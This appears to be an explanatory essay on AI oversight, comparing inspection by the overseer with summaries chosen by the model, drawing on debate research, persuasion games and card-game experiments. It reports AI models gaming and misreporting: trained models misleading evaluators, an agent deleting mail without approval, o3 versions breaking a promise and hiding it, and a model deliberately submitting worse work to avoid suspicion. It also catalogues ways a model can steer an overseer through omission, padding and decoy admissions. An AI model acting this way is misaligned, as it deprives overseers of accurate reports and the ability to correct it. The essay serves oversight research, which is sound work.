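# Who Chooses What the Overseer Sees: Inspection by the Overseer and Summaries by the Model in AI Oversight

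## What an overseer sees and who chooses it

AI oversight means checking what an AI system produces and deciding whether to accept it. Much of that output is now too long for anyone to check in full. Suppose an AI agent searches the scientific literature overnight and delivers a report on whether a certain coating protects water pipes from corrosion. The report contains 300 statements traceable to a source, and the engineer who must accept or reject it has an hour, which allows twelve seconds per statement.

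The numbers are invented but fair. According to *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), a research report written by AI agents may contain hundreds of claims, and verifying just one can take hours. The researchers recruited PhD-level specialists and let each of them pick reports on questions from their own field. They sampled forty claims from each report, favouring the important and risky ones, and hid among them some test claims whose status they already knew. The specialists judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly. So a reviewer with the right training and far fewer claims to check still does rather badly, and the engineer would not get through forty claims in an hour anyway.

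Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, and they define it in two ways. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the skills a task needs. Dario Amodei and colleagues had defined it in 2016 as the problem of making a limited amount of human oversight go far enough to train a system well. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) expect the shortage of human oversight to become a problem first. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and Bodkin and colleagues think this volume threatens to overwhelm human reviewers long before the work becomes too hard for an expert to follow.

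With the pipe report, the engineer could check any one statement but not all of them, so a good choice of statements to check helps a great deal. A good choice helps much less when the overseer cannot judge an item even when looking directly at it.

"Overseer" here means the person or weaker model that must accept or reject a stronger model's work. Writers on debate call this party the judge, proof theorists call it the verifier, and economists call it the receiver. The engineer, as overseer, can spend the hour in two ways. In overseer-selected inspection, the overseer decides which parts of the full record to look at. The engineer opens the agent's saved sources and picks statements to trace. In a model-selected summary, the model under review, or an AI assistant, decides which parts to show the overseer. The engineer reads two pages of key findings, each with its best supporting passage.

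Neither inspection by the overseer nor a summary by the model is obviously better. An overseer who inspects a long record wastes effort because most of it is dull. A summary by an honest model directs the overseer's time to what matters, but a dishonest model can use its summary to steer the overseer elsewhere, and the two summaries may look the same.

### Three separate questions

The statement "the reviewer can see the evidence" combines three questions, though people often treat it as describing one property of a review. The answer to one question does not settle the others.

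Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, asked judges to answer questions about short stories they had not read, with the help of debaters who had. The stories averaged 27,700 characters, and the two debaters together could reveal at most 500 characters in a round, or 1.8% of an average story. The judges could ask for whatever they liked and stop when they liked, but the debaters chose which lines to reveal.

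Some guarantee that the material is genuine is close to essential, since two debaters cannot usefully argue about a coin toss if nobody ever uncovers the coin. Michael and colleagues' debaters could support their arguments with certified quotes, which are excerpts that the interface marks as verbatim, though the overseer did not choose them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed debate between AI systems, lets debaters reveal small pieces of a question too large to show, but only if a revealed piece "cannot be a lie".

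Genuine quotes can still mislead, though. Suppose the agent found eight trials of the pipe coating and quotes, word for word, only the five that went well. The engineer comes away with the wrong idea. The sources can also be unreliable. Huang and colleagues warn against treating "supported by a text" as if it meant "supported by scientific consensus", since a cited paper may be outdated or disputed.

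It also matters whether anyone with an opposing interest may add to the material. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a legal contract several thousand pages long, which expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify. If a second AI, trained to find flaws in contracts, points to a few bad lines, a person can quickly judge whether those lines are bad. In the pipe case, such a critic would produce the three missing trials without the engineer having to know to look for them. This depends on the critic being able to find the fault and gaining something by reporting it. A second model with no reward for finding faults is a weaker safeguard.

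The table sorts six protocols by these questions. "Fixed record" means the full material behind a claim, stored so that the model cannot change it after learning what the overseer will inspect.

| Protocol | What happens | Who selects the material? | Is it guaranteed genuine? | May an opponent add to it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain summary | The model describes its own work and the overseer reads the description. | The model | No | No |
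| Summary with certified quotes | The model backs its description with excerpts that software has matched to the fixed record. | The model | The quotes are; the rest is not | No |
| Consultancy | One model argues for an assigned answer, which may be wrong, and the judge may question it. | The model, in response to the judge's questions | Only certified quotes, if the rules provide them | No |
| Debate | Two models argue for opposing answers before a judge. | Both models | Only certified quotes, if the rules provide them | Yes |
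| Cross-examination | A questioner puts questions to separate copies of a model that cannot see one another's answers. | The questioner picks the questions | The answers really came from the copies, but may be false | Yes, when the questioner is the opposing debater |
| Random audit | The overseer draws items by lot from a complete list and checks each against the fixed record. | Chance, under the overseer's control | Yes, as far as the record is | No |

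"Consultancy" means different things in some of these rows. Michael and colleagues made their consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, as a worst-case stand-in for a model trained to sound right to people who cannot tell whether it is. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), consultancy only means that there is no critic, and nobody has to argue for a falsehood. A consultancy score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version produced it.

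Cross-examination lets a debater select some of what the judge sees. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, a report on debate research at OpenAI in late 2019, added it because dishonest debaters kept evading attacks on their statements by claiming to have meant something else. Under the new rule, the opponent could question a copy of the debater as it stood just after making the statement. But the opponent could ask the question perhaps ten times and show the judge whichever answer suited best. That may be a reasonable way to expose a liar, but the judge still sees a sample chosen by an interested party.

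The random audit can check only what is on the list it draws from. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work through the case of an organizer checking an AI-made conference schedule for clashes. The organizer writes out every requirement the schedule must meet before questioning the model, so the model's answers can't change what the organizer checks. If the model wrote the list, the overseer would be drawing at random from the model's selection. Even a complete list of the 300 statements in the pipe report would not let an audit find the three trials that the report leaves out. To find those, the engineer would have to draw from the trials the agent retrieved.

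### Soundness and completeness

A review can go wrong by accepting a bad report or by rejecting a good one. The terms for these errors come from interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful, untrusted prover before deciding whether to accept a claim. Soundness means that the verifier rarely accepts false claims, and completeness means that it usually accepts true claims when the prover defends them honestly.

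Soundness and completeness are each trivial to achieve alone. An engineer who rejects every report has perfect soundness, and one who accepts every report has perfect completeness. A single accuracy figure can mislead for the same reason. Huang and colleagues planted four unsupported test claims for every supported one, so a reviewer who marked them all "unsupported" without reading them would have been 80% accurate, compared with 60.8% for the specialists.

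Suppose the engineer is testing the claim that all 300 statements in the pipe report match their sources, and has time for six checks of ten minutes each. If one statement is wrong, six random checks will find it 2% of the time. The engineer will accept the false claim the other 98% of the time, so the review is hardly sound. If thirty statements are wrong, six random checks will catch at least one just under half the time. Because the same procedure is nearly worthless against a single planted error and moderately useful against general sloppiness, it makes little sense to call a review "sound" without naming the claim it is meant to test.

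With a plain summary, there is no such number to compute. A dishonest model can present a false report with the same summary an honest model would have written for a true report, and nothing in the procedure reduces its chance of being accepted.

Human mistakes reduce completeness. Zhang and colleagues call a review (δ, γ)-certified if it accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, whatever the model does, and accepts a true claim from an honest model with probability at least 1 − γ. In their protocol, one failed check ends the review. Suppose the report is flawless, the model answers every question properly, and the engineer carries out each check correctly 95% of the time. The guaranteed chance of acceptance is then 0.95⁶, or about 74%, after six checks and about 21% after thirty. More checks improve soundness but reduce completeness, which falls faster if the reviewer is tired or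 lacks the necessary expertise.

A protocol can do well on both measures and still leave the overseer misled, because both concern only the claim under test. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises the possibility that an exchange may verify the right proposition while leading the overseer to a reading of the evidence that the model chose for strategic reasons. Even an engineer who confirmed all 300 statements would have established only that the report quotes its sources faithfully, not that the coating works, because the three missing trials also bear on that question.

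### Why most real reviews are mixtures

A reviewer who navigates a record usually does so through an index, a search tool or a summary that a model built, so the two arrangements are harder to separate in practice than in theory.

The simplest mixture is a conversation. In one of Bowman and colleagues' experiments, people had five minutes to answer questions about a 5,000-word story that would ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read, so they had to rely on a chat assistant to find the relevant parts. They chose what to ask, and the assistant chose what to show them in reply. They scored higher than the assistant did alone and higher than they did unaided, although the assistant was only unreliable and had not been told to deceive them. Reviewers may also have less control over the questions than it seems, because a model's answers can steer what they ask next, as Zhang, Foster and Sedoc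 point out.

In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) built and tested a more elaborate mixture, a tool for checking AI agents that browse the web. They went through the logs of 96 tasks by hand and found that an agent took about twelve steps on average, of which only about three mattered for verifying its answer. The rest were page loads, dead ends and failed clicks. HANSEL therefore has a language model pick out the pages that count as evidence and shows them to the user live, with the agent's search terms and filters still in place. The user can change a filter and see what happens, which is real inspection, but the model decides where the inspection starts. It found 86.3% of the pages that human annotators had marked as evidence, so roughly one in seven were not shown. The log it works from also includes the agent's written reasoning, so the agent has at least some chance to influence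 which pages look important.

AI companies seem to be drifting into mixtures of this kind without having designed them. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who writes that colleagues increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world" and that Selsam now barely looks at raw code. A pseudonymous colleague of Selsam's says there is no real choice but to have a second copy of the model read what the first one wrote. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI lab using a scalable oversight protocol, such as debate, in production. Shah and colleagues warn that human reviewers may over-rely on the assistant. A reviewer whom it "spoon-feeds" a persuasive explanation may defer to it every time and so provide no safeguard.

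So it is more useful to put the three questions to each layer of a review than to ask whether the whole review is inspection or summary. Suppose the engineer can search the agent's saved sources. The files may be genuine, and the engineer types the queries, but a model built the index, and the files include only what the agent chose to fetch. If a search for trials that found no benefit returns nothing, there may be no such trials, the index may have missed them, or the agent may never have saved them. Opening some of the stored files at random can expose a bad index, but finding a trial the agent never saved requires a search the agent did not run, either by the engineer or by a critic with a reason to run one.

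## How a model can steer attention by what it shows

A report can mislead an overseer even if every sentence in it is true, as the pipe report did by omitting three trials. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways a language model can mislead. Fabrication is producing false content, such as an invented citation. Omission is leaving out relevant true information. Pragmatic distortion is making technically true statements that mislead through framing, emphasis or implication. Tracing statements to their sources catches fabrication but rarely catches omission or pragmatic distortion.

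### Six channels and how to notice them

The most direct way for a model to steer attention is to leave out unfavourable facts, such as those three trials. The engineer is unlikely to notice the omission from the report alone, but comparing counts may reveal it. If the agent's log lists eight downloaded trials and the report cites five, somebody should ask about the difference. A report on a much-studied product that contains no disappointing results is also a bad sign. An engineer who knows how the agent selects evidence can discount it accordingly, though working out by how much takes some probability theory.

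A fact can also be in the report but have no effect on the reader because of where it appears and how little emphasis it gets. Suppose the coating peels above 60°C and the pipes carry hot water. The report opens with the average reduction in corrosion, repeats it in a chart, and mentions the temperature limit in statement 240, under "application notes". The engineer can check for this by looking for qualifications that appear far from the claims they qualify. This is easier if the engineer writes down what would rule the coating out before opening the report, then searches for those terms.

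A model can use up the overseer's time by padding a report. Suppose only ten of a report's fifty statements bear on whether the coating works. Six random checks would include at least one of those ten about 76% of the time. If the model adds 250 accurate statements about the chemistry of corrosion, the chance falls to about 19%. Padding is fairly easy to recognize, because the engineer could delete most of the report without weakening its conclusion.

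A model can admit minor faults as decoys. The pipe report might end with a frank list of limitations, including a misprinted year and a conversion error that the agent has since corrected. The engineer spends twenty minutes checking the list, finds it accurate, and concludes that the agent is candid. An overseer can look for decoys by supposing that each admitted fault is as bad as it could be. If the decision would still be the same, the list didn't help the overseer make it.

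A reassuring account of the process can have a similar effect. The agent may write that it compared every figure with the original paper. Agents have given inaccurate reports of their own work, but even if this claim is true, the report may still omit the unfavourable trials. A useful account gives the engineer details to check, such as the search terms and the reason for discarding each result, instead of only calling the work "thorough" or "rigorous".

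In a conversation, the model's answers can shape the overseer's next question. For example, an engineer asks whether a coating has drawbacks. The model replies, truthfully, that it takes two days to cure, and offers to compare curing times across brands. The engineer spends the next ten minutes on curing and doesn't ask about other drawbacks. Rereading the transcript will reveal this, because each new question follows up on something the model had just mentioned. Comparing the transcript with a list of questions written beforehand also helps.

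### Loss without intent

All six signs can appear in the work of a system that hides nothing. Suppose one model summarizes each trial, another summarizes groups of those summaries, a third condenses the groups by topic, and a fourth writes the engineer's two pages. If each layer keeps a given fact with probability 0.9, the fact reaches the engineer with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. If the losses are independent, all three unfavourable trials reach the engineer with probability 0.66³, or about 0.28, so at least one will probably be missing even though each layer did a decent job.

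That calculation treats all facts alike, but real summarizers do not. According to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), compression first discards specific numbers, edge cases and exceptions to general rules. If each layer keeps an exception with probability 0.7, the exception survives all four layers with probability 0.24. Exceptions are often the unfavourable facts, so a report can sound more confident than its sources even though nothing in the system favours confidence. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) notes that models also use material unevenly depending on its position in the input. It cites an earlier comparison in which layered summarizing helped with scientific papers, which have a prescribed structure, but made results worse in every other domain.

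Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI ran into these problems in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), when they trained GPT-3 to summarize novels far too long for it to read at once. The model summarized short sections, then batches of those summaries, and so on up to the whole book, which took four layers for very long books. Each step aimed to shorten the text by a factor of five to ten. This let people supervise summaries of books they had not read, and a few of the summaries came close to human quality. But summaries of whole books scored significantly lower than the output of any single step, because errors accumulated at each layer.

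Some of the losses came from the layering. Wu and colleagues describe a novel in which resentment builds through small details that together form a main theme but are each too minor for a chapter summary. In *Pride and Prejudice*, the model mistook an invitation to dance for a marriage proposal when it was given the passage out of context. Raters judged each summary only against its direct input, so a rater near the top could not tell what an earlier layer had dropped. A reader who doubts a fact in the final summary can trace it through the layers to the original passage, but cannot do this for a fact that was left out.

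AI agents now do something similar with their own working memory. When an agent's history approaches the limit of what the model can take in, the software replaces it with a summary, a step developers call compaction. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), OpenAI's coding agent Codex warns users that multiple compactions can make the model less accurate.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested whether compaction preserves a user's standing instructions. They asked an agent to review an inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until told. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, when prompted only to continue, it deleted mail without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction to wait. In their wider tests, the summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on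 average. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that in real coding sessions, compaction dropped rules about how to work and what not to do six times more often than specifications of what to build.

An agent that has just broken a rule could therefore accurately tell its overseer that it followed every instruction in its context.

Even a false report is weak evidence of a wish to mislead. A language model usually picks each word by a weighted random draw among candidates. In one test, *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) gave a model an equipment log with seven warnings, asked whether the log recorded more than five, and measured the weights on "Yes" and "No" before the draw. The draw sometimes produced the false answer even though the true one had more weight. When the false answer had more weight, the model may have misread the log.

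### How training can reward steering

Training could make a model steer its overseers even if the model has no plan to deceive them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and training makes highly rated kinds of output more frequent. The ratings depend on what the raters see. Suppose raters approve 80% of pipe reports that mention no failed trial and 50% of those that do. A report that happens to omit a failed trial will tend to earn more reward, so training makes omissions more common. This can happen even if the model doesn't represent the rater. If raters could see all eight trials, they might well penalize omissions, which would reverse the incentive.

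Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. Evaluators judged the models' work before and after RLHF, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. RLHF raised the approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely improved. Evaluators became much worse at catching errors. With one reward model, they approved 65.1% of wrong answers about stories after training, up from 41.0%. They approved 47.9% of wrong programs, up from 29.6%.

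Several of the trained model's methods resemble the channels above. It picked out passages that supported a wrong answer, and sometimes invented them. It argued consistently for the wrong conclusion, whereas the original model had contradicted itself. Its programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied on writing a few simple tests, which the faulty programs tended to pass. It also made fewer of the errors that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

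Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems with the experiment, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The training code had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions lacked the information needed to answer them, and the reward model never saw the stories at all. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these faults in one of the three settings and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the model no longer gained reward while becoming less correct. When they cut the stories short again and kept the newer model, accuracy fell back to about chance but that pattern did not return, so the original effect seems fragile. They did not repeat the human study.

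Wen and colleagues replied, in a section of *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that they withheld the stories from the reward model on purpose, because real supervisors have no time to check a long text. This is a reasonable defence of the reward model's setup, since an overseer who reads only a summary is in much the same position. It is a weaker defence of the setup for the model under training, which usually could not have found the right answer either and had little to gain from honesty. The experiment gives some idea of what a model can learn from a grader that doesn't see the record, but its percentages are a poor guide to ordinary RLHF.

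In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether a model does what its developers and users want or what it thinks its grader will reward. Usually nobody can tell, because the grader rewards what the developers want, so both kinds of model behave identically. The researchers therefore trained two copies of the same model to hold opposite beliefs about what the grader and users preferred. One copy's training data included thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which, for example, the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and users preferred double ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers measured reward-seeking by how much the two copies' code differed in the direction of the grader's supposed preferences.

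The reversal matters because a model that learns only that the grader likes single quotation marks may infer that users like them too. The researchers found models doing this in early trials without an opposing party.

They applied the method to four saved versions from one training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users, company leadership and an invented EU law. Conflicts that did not involve the grader showed little or no such trend. The researchers then used the method to test honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time if its documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if they described one that rewarded honesty. For an early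 version, the figures were 40% and 24%. In one transcript, which the researchers chose as an illustration, the late version broke its promise and did not tell the user.

Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. On one measure of coding style, an open-weight model's average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

These were unreleased versions of o3, and the trend was clear on only two of the four main coding tests. No one asked the models to summarize evidence for a reviewer, either. Still, the results suggest that a model may disclose a fault only because it expects a grader to reward disclosure, and an overseer reading its summaries could not easily tell whether that was the reason. Højmark and colleagues also cite a case from Anthropic's published testing of Claude Mythos. A model had obtained the correct answers without authorization, and it deliberately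 submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

### Tests of selective truth

An overseer could use a second AI to flag one-sided evidence. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested an easier task, reporting a conflict when both sides are shown. AI judges received a claim with evidence for and against it, and could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. On 150 claims that the dataset labels as conflicting, four recent models gave a one-sided verdict 21% to 48% of the time, even though the instructions strongly encouraged the "conflicting" label and included three worked examples. With neutral instructions, the rates were about 59% to 64%.

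Judges that gave one-sided verdicts often recognized the conflict when asked about it separately. In a fresh conversation, Xu asked each model whether the same evidence contained material support on both sides. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes for 29 of the 44 claims on which it had given a one-sided verdict, and Claude Sonnet 5 for 28 of 45, each time quoting a passage from both sides. The other two judges did too poorly on a check of the method for their answers to count. An overseer who uses an AI judge should therefore ask separately about opposing evidence. Adding more judges may not help. When an older panel of three decided by majority, nearly half of its one-sided verdicts overruled a judge that had declined to take a side.

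Xu's percentages depend on the dataset's labels, which no independent reviewer has confirmed. The judges were also about as ready to give a firm verdict when the evidence was insufficient as when it conflicted, so the problem may be a general tendency to give a verdict rather than leave a question open. Xu also supplied all the evidence. A judge who received only the five favourable pipe trials could not see that the evidence conflicted.

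In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) gave a small Qwen model pairs of documents that disagreed on a fact, such as whether the first Pokémon game came out in 1996 or 1989, and told it to describe any disagreement before answering. It did so only 35.3% of the time. Otherwise it usually gave one document's answer as fact.

They then found two separate signals inside the model, one tracking which document the answer would follow and the other tracking whether the answer would disclose the conflict. Strengthening the disclosure signal made the model acknowledge the conflict in up to 46 of 109 cases where the instruction alone had failed. The most successful version also strengthened a signal against taking sides. So getting a model to rely on the better source may not make it mention the worse one. But this model, with 0.8 billion parameters, is tiny by current standards, and larger ones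 may well disclose more.

None of these experiments showed a model choosing true facts to lead a reviewer away from a fault it knew about. Human consultants in oversight experiments have done something similar by hiding evidence from judges. In the Mythos case, the closest AI example here, the model apparently shaped its work around what a checker would notice, but by submitting worse work rather than by selecting evidence.

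The lack of examples may partly reflect a lack of tests. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks for deception. All of them test fabrication, but only nine test omission and three touch on pragmatic distortion. Omission is hard to test because somebody has to specify what the model should have mentioned. Shi and colleagues suspect that a model deceiving strategically might prefer true but misleading statements, since they are the hardest to detect and penalize. This is plausible but has not been shown.

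### Honest summaries select too

The fact that a model chose what to show is not by itself evidence against it, because an honest summary also has to select. Wu and colleagues' model had to discard roughly 80% to 90% of the text at every step, and an engineer with one hour has no use for a summary that keeps everything. An overseer who rejected every summary with something missing would reject all the honest ones, and the review would lose any completeness it had.

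But an honest selection and a slanted one can match word for word, so the engineer can tell them apart only by checking something outside the report, such as the list of trials the agent retrieved.

Whether the three trials disappeared by accident or by design makes little difference to the pipes, but it matters a good deal to anyone trying to fix the system. Wang and colleagues dealt with accidental loss by having a separate program extract the user's instructions and attach them to the summary, and over 90% of the instructions survived. Their summarizer had no incentive to drop something else instead. A model rewarded in training for winning approval might do so, because blocking one way of winning approval leaves the same reward for using another.

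## What persuasion games say about who should pick the evidence

Economists study selective evidence using models called persuasion games. In these games, a sender who knows the evidence wants the overseer to make a particular decision. The sender can hide evidence but cannot forge it. The pipe agent is roughly in the sender's position if its training rewarded it for winning approval and its quotes are certified.

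The best-known result suggests that omission may not be much of a problem. Suppose the sender holds one card, equally likely to have any value from 1 to 9, and wants the overseer's estimate of it to be as high as possible. The sender can show the card or hide it. A sender with a 9 will show it. A hidden card must then be an 8 or lower, with an average of 4.5, so a sender with an 8 also does better by showing it. The same reasoning applies to the 7, and so on down, until the overseer can assume that any hidden card is a 1. Economists call this unravelling. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) derived it for a salesman who may conceal facts about a product but not misstate them. The salesman discloses everything because the buyer assumes the worst about anything missing. Sanford Grossman published a similar argument the same year.

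Milgrom's argument requires that the buyer can tell when something is missing. Suppose that half the time the sender cannot show the card for some innocent reason, and the overseer can't tell when. Senders with a 5 or higher still show it if they can, but those with a 4 or lower now do better by keeping quiet. The overseer's best estimate of a hidden card is about 4.2, because most hidden cards are hidden for innocent reasons. The engineer has the same problem with the pipe report, since an agent that mentions no failed trial may not have found one.

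Unravelling also fails when the overseer has time for only part of the evidence. A sender who holds two 9s and may show only one card has to hide a 9, so a hidden card isn't proof of a low one. The overseer has to guess the hidden part from the visible part, and the right guess depends on who chose what to show. Glazer and Rubinstein (2006), in *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, give the example of an election with ten voters. Someone who knows all ten views tells you that three particular voters support candidate A. If a friend mentions this in conversation, it suggests that A is ahead. It is weak evidence if the speaker is trying to persuade you that A will win, because they could have gone looking for three supporters.

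### Two cards, one look

Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, used a card game small enough to solve completely. The sender receives two cards, each equally likely to have any value from 1 to 9. The hand is good if the cards add up to at least 11. The overseer wants to accept good hands and reject bad ones, while the sender wants every hand accepted. The overseer can see only one card. Of the 81 possible hands, 36 are good, so an overseer who rejects every hand is right about 45 of them.

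Suppose the overseer sees a 6. If the overseer picked that card at random, the other card is equally likely to be any value from 1 to 9. Five of those values bring the total to 11 or more, so the hand is good with probability 5/9 and the overseer should accept. Now suppose the sender showed the 6 because it was the higher card. The other card can't be above 6, which leaves eleven possible hands. Only three are good: 6 and 5, 5 and 6, and 6 and 6. The probability is therefore 3/11, and the overseer should reject.

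The table gives the same calculation for the other high cards. No hand is good if its higher card is a 5 or lower.

| Card seen | Chance of a good hand if the overseer drew the card at random | Chance of a good hand if the sender showed the higher card |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8/9 (89%) | 15/17 (88%) |
| 8 | 7/9 (78%) | 11/15 (73%) |
| 7 | 6/9 (67%) | 7/13 (54%) |
| 6 | 5/9 (56%) | 3/11 (27%) |
| 5 | 4/9 (44%) | 0/9 (0%) |

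An overseer who checks a card at random and ignores anything the sender says should accept if the card is 6 or higher. Accepting is right for 5 + 6 + 7 + 8 = 26 hands, and rejecting when the card is 5 or lower is right for 9 + 8 + 7 + 6 + 5 = 35, so the overseer decides correctly on 61 of the 81 hands.

An overseer who lets the sender show the higher card should accept a 7 or higher. This rule accepts 7 + 11 + 15 = 33 good hands and 6 + 4 + 2 = 12 bad ones. It rejects the other 33 bad hands and three good ones, so the overseer judges 66 hands correctly.

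So the overseer does better when the interested party picks the card, because a card shown as the sender's best also sets an upper limit on the hidden one, while a card drawn at random gives no information about the other card. The overseer gains only by allowing for that limit. An overseer who accepts the sender's 6s as if they had been drawn at random gets 61 hands right, which is no better than the random check, and all 20 errors are bad hands accepted.

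The totals don't show how the two reviews differ in soundness and completeness. The random check accepts 22% of bad hands and rejects 28% of good ones. When the sender chooses and the cut-off is 7, the review accepts 27% of bad hands and rejects 8% of good ones, so the random check is sounder but less complete. An overseer who mainly fears accepting something bad can still let the sender choose and raise the cut-off to 8. The review then accepts 13% of bad hands and rejects 28% of good ones, which makes it sounder than the random check and equally complete.

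### Fixing the rule in advance

All of this assumes that the sender shows the higher card, which a sender will do only if the overseer's way of deciding rewards it. Glazer and Rubinstein therefore asked how well an overseer can do by announcing a decision rule in advance and keeping to it, when the sender exploits the rule as far as possible. In their 2004 paper, *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, the sender makes a claim about both cards and the overseer chooses which one to check. In their 2006 model, the sender chooses which card to reveal. The best achievable result for the card game is 66 hands out of 81 in both models.

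The proof that no rule can make fewer errors than the cut-off of 7 uses groups of three hands. One such group has the good hand 9 and 2, the bad hand 9 and 1, and the bad hand 1 and 2. If a rule accepts the good hand after the overseer sees the 9, a sender with 9 and 1 can wrongly win acceptance by behaving the same way. If it accepts the good hand after the overseer sees the 2, a sender with 1 and 2 can do the same. Rejecting the good hand is also an error. Every rule therefore makes at least one error in the group. If the rule involves chance, the three error probabilities add up to at least one. Burdea and colleagues found 15 such groups with no hand in common, so every rule makes at least 15 errors. The cut-off of 7 makes exactly 15.

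When the overseer does the checking, it can reach 66 by asking the sender for a claim about both cards, looking at the one the sender says is higher, and accepting if that card is a 7 or more. A sender with a high card will point to it, so the overseer ends up looking at the card the sender would have shown anyway. This is why letting the overseer choose makes no difference to the best result.

A more obvious use of the check is to catch liars. The overseer asks for both values, turns over one card at random, and accepts if the claimed total is at least 11 and the visible card matches the claim. This rule accepts every good hand. But the sender can pass off any bad hand except a pair of 1s as good by misstating one card, and the overseer misses that lie half the time. Against a sender who fully exploits this, the overseer can expect to judge 22 hands wrong and 59 right, which is slightly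 worse than ignoring the sender.

Keeping to the cut-off of 7 means rejecting some good hands, such as two 6s. The overseer might be tempted to make an exception for anyone who shows a 6 and says that the other card is also a 6. But then everyone whose higher card is a 6 will make the same claim. The overseer will accept three more good hands and eight more bad ones, and the score will fall from 66 to 61. An engineer makes the same kind of exception by relaxing the acceptance standard when weak evidence comes with a good explanation.

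Glazer and Rubinstein also proved that the best rule can be stable without a binding promise. If the sender plays the strategy the rule was designed for, the overseer has no reason to depart from the rule. But worse patterns can be just as stable. Burdea and colleagues describe one for the game in which the sender chooses the card. Senders with good hands show their lower card, senders with bad hands show their higher card, and the overseer rejects everything. Since the overseer rejects everything, no sender gains by changing, and the overseer gets 45 hands right, the same as with no evidence. This can't happen when the overseer chooses the card, because the overseer can always check one at random and get 61 right. Letting the overseer choose therefore raises the worst stable result from 45 to 61 and leaves the best one at 66. Announcing a rule in advance also helps, because it tells both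 sides which pattern to play.

### When choosing the check does help

The tie at 66 depends on the structure of the card game. One of Glazer and Rubinstein's 2004 examples, restated in terms of the pipes, gives a different result. Suppose the coating had an even chance of passing each of three tests, for heat, salt and pressure. The engineer wants to accept it if it passed at least two, but can verify only one result. If the agent picks which result to show, the best rules are wrong in two of the eight possible cases. One such rule is to accept the coating if the agent proves that it passed either the heat test or the salt test.

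There is a better rule if the engineer picks which test to check. The engineer asks the agent to name two tests that the coating passed, tosses a coin to choose one, and accepts the coating if it did pass that test. When the coating passed only one test, the agent has to lie about another, and the engineer catches the lie half the time. This happens in three of the eight cases, so the expected number of errors is 1.5 in eight. Because the agent commits to two claims without knowing which one the engineer will check, the engineer also learns something about the unchecked claim.

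The advantage of a random check can be larger when one piece of evidence means nothing alone. Glazer and Rubinstein consider a lawyer who says that two witnesses contradict each other, and a judge with time to investigate only one. If each witness could have given any of ten accounts, a judge who checks the lawyer's claims at random should expect five errors in 100 cases, compared with nine under the best rule without a random check.

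An overseer who has to let the sender choose the evidence can still specify in advance what will count. In the 2006 paper, Glazer and Rubinstein imagine five yes-or-no facts, each equally likely to favour the sender. The overseer wants to accept if at least three do, but the sender can present only two. If the overseer accepts any two favourable facts, it makes an error in all ten of the 32 cases in which exactly two facts are favourable. If the overseer instead numbers the facts from 1 to 5 and accepts only when the sender shows two favourable facts with consecutive numbers, such as 2 and 3, only four of those ten cases still lead to an error. This rule adds one error, when only facts 1, 3 and 5 are favourable and the sender has no consecutive pair to show, so the total falls from ten errors to five.

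The numbering can be arbitrary, as long as the sender doesn't choose it. A looser version for the pipe report would be to decide, before the agent starts writing, which trials its summary must quote, for instance the two largest, so that the agent can't pick the two most flattering.

### The card game in a laboratory

Burdea and colleagues had 192 students at the University of Nottingham play the card game for money over 30 rounds. In one arm senders revealed a card, and in the other overseers chose which card to see. Senders in both arms also made a claim, which could be false, about both cards. Players changed partners each round but kept their roles, and both arms used the same deals.

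Overseers made the right decision 76.7% of the time when senders revealed the card and 78.2% when they chose it themselves. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.641). With only eight independent groups of players per arm, the experiment could easily have missed a small advantage.

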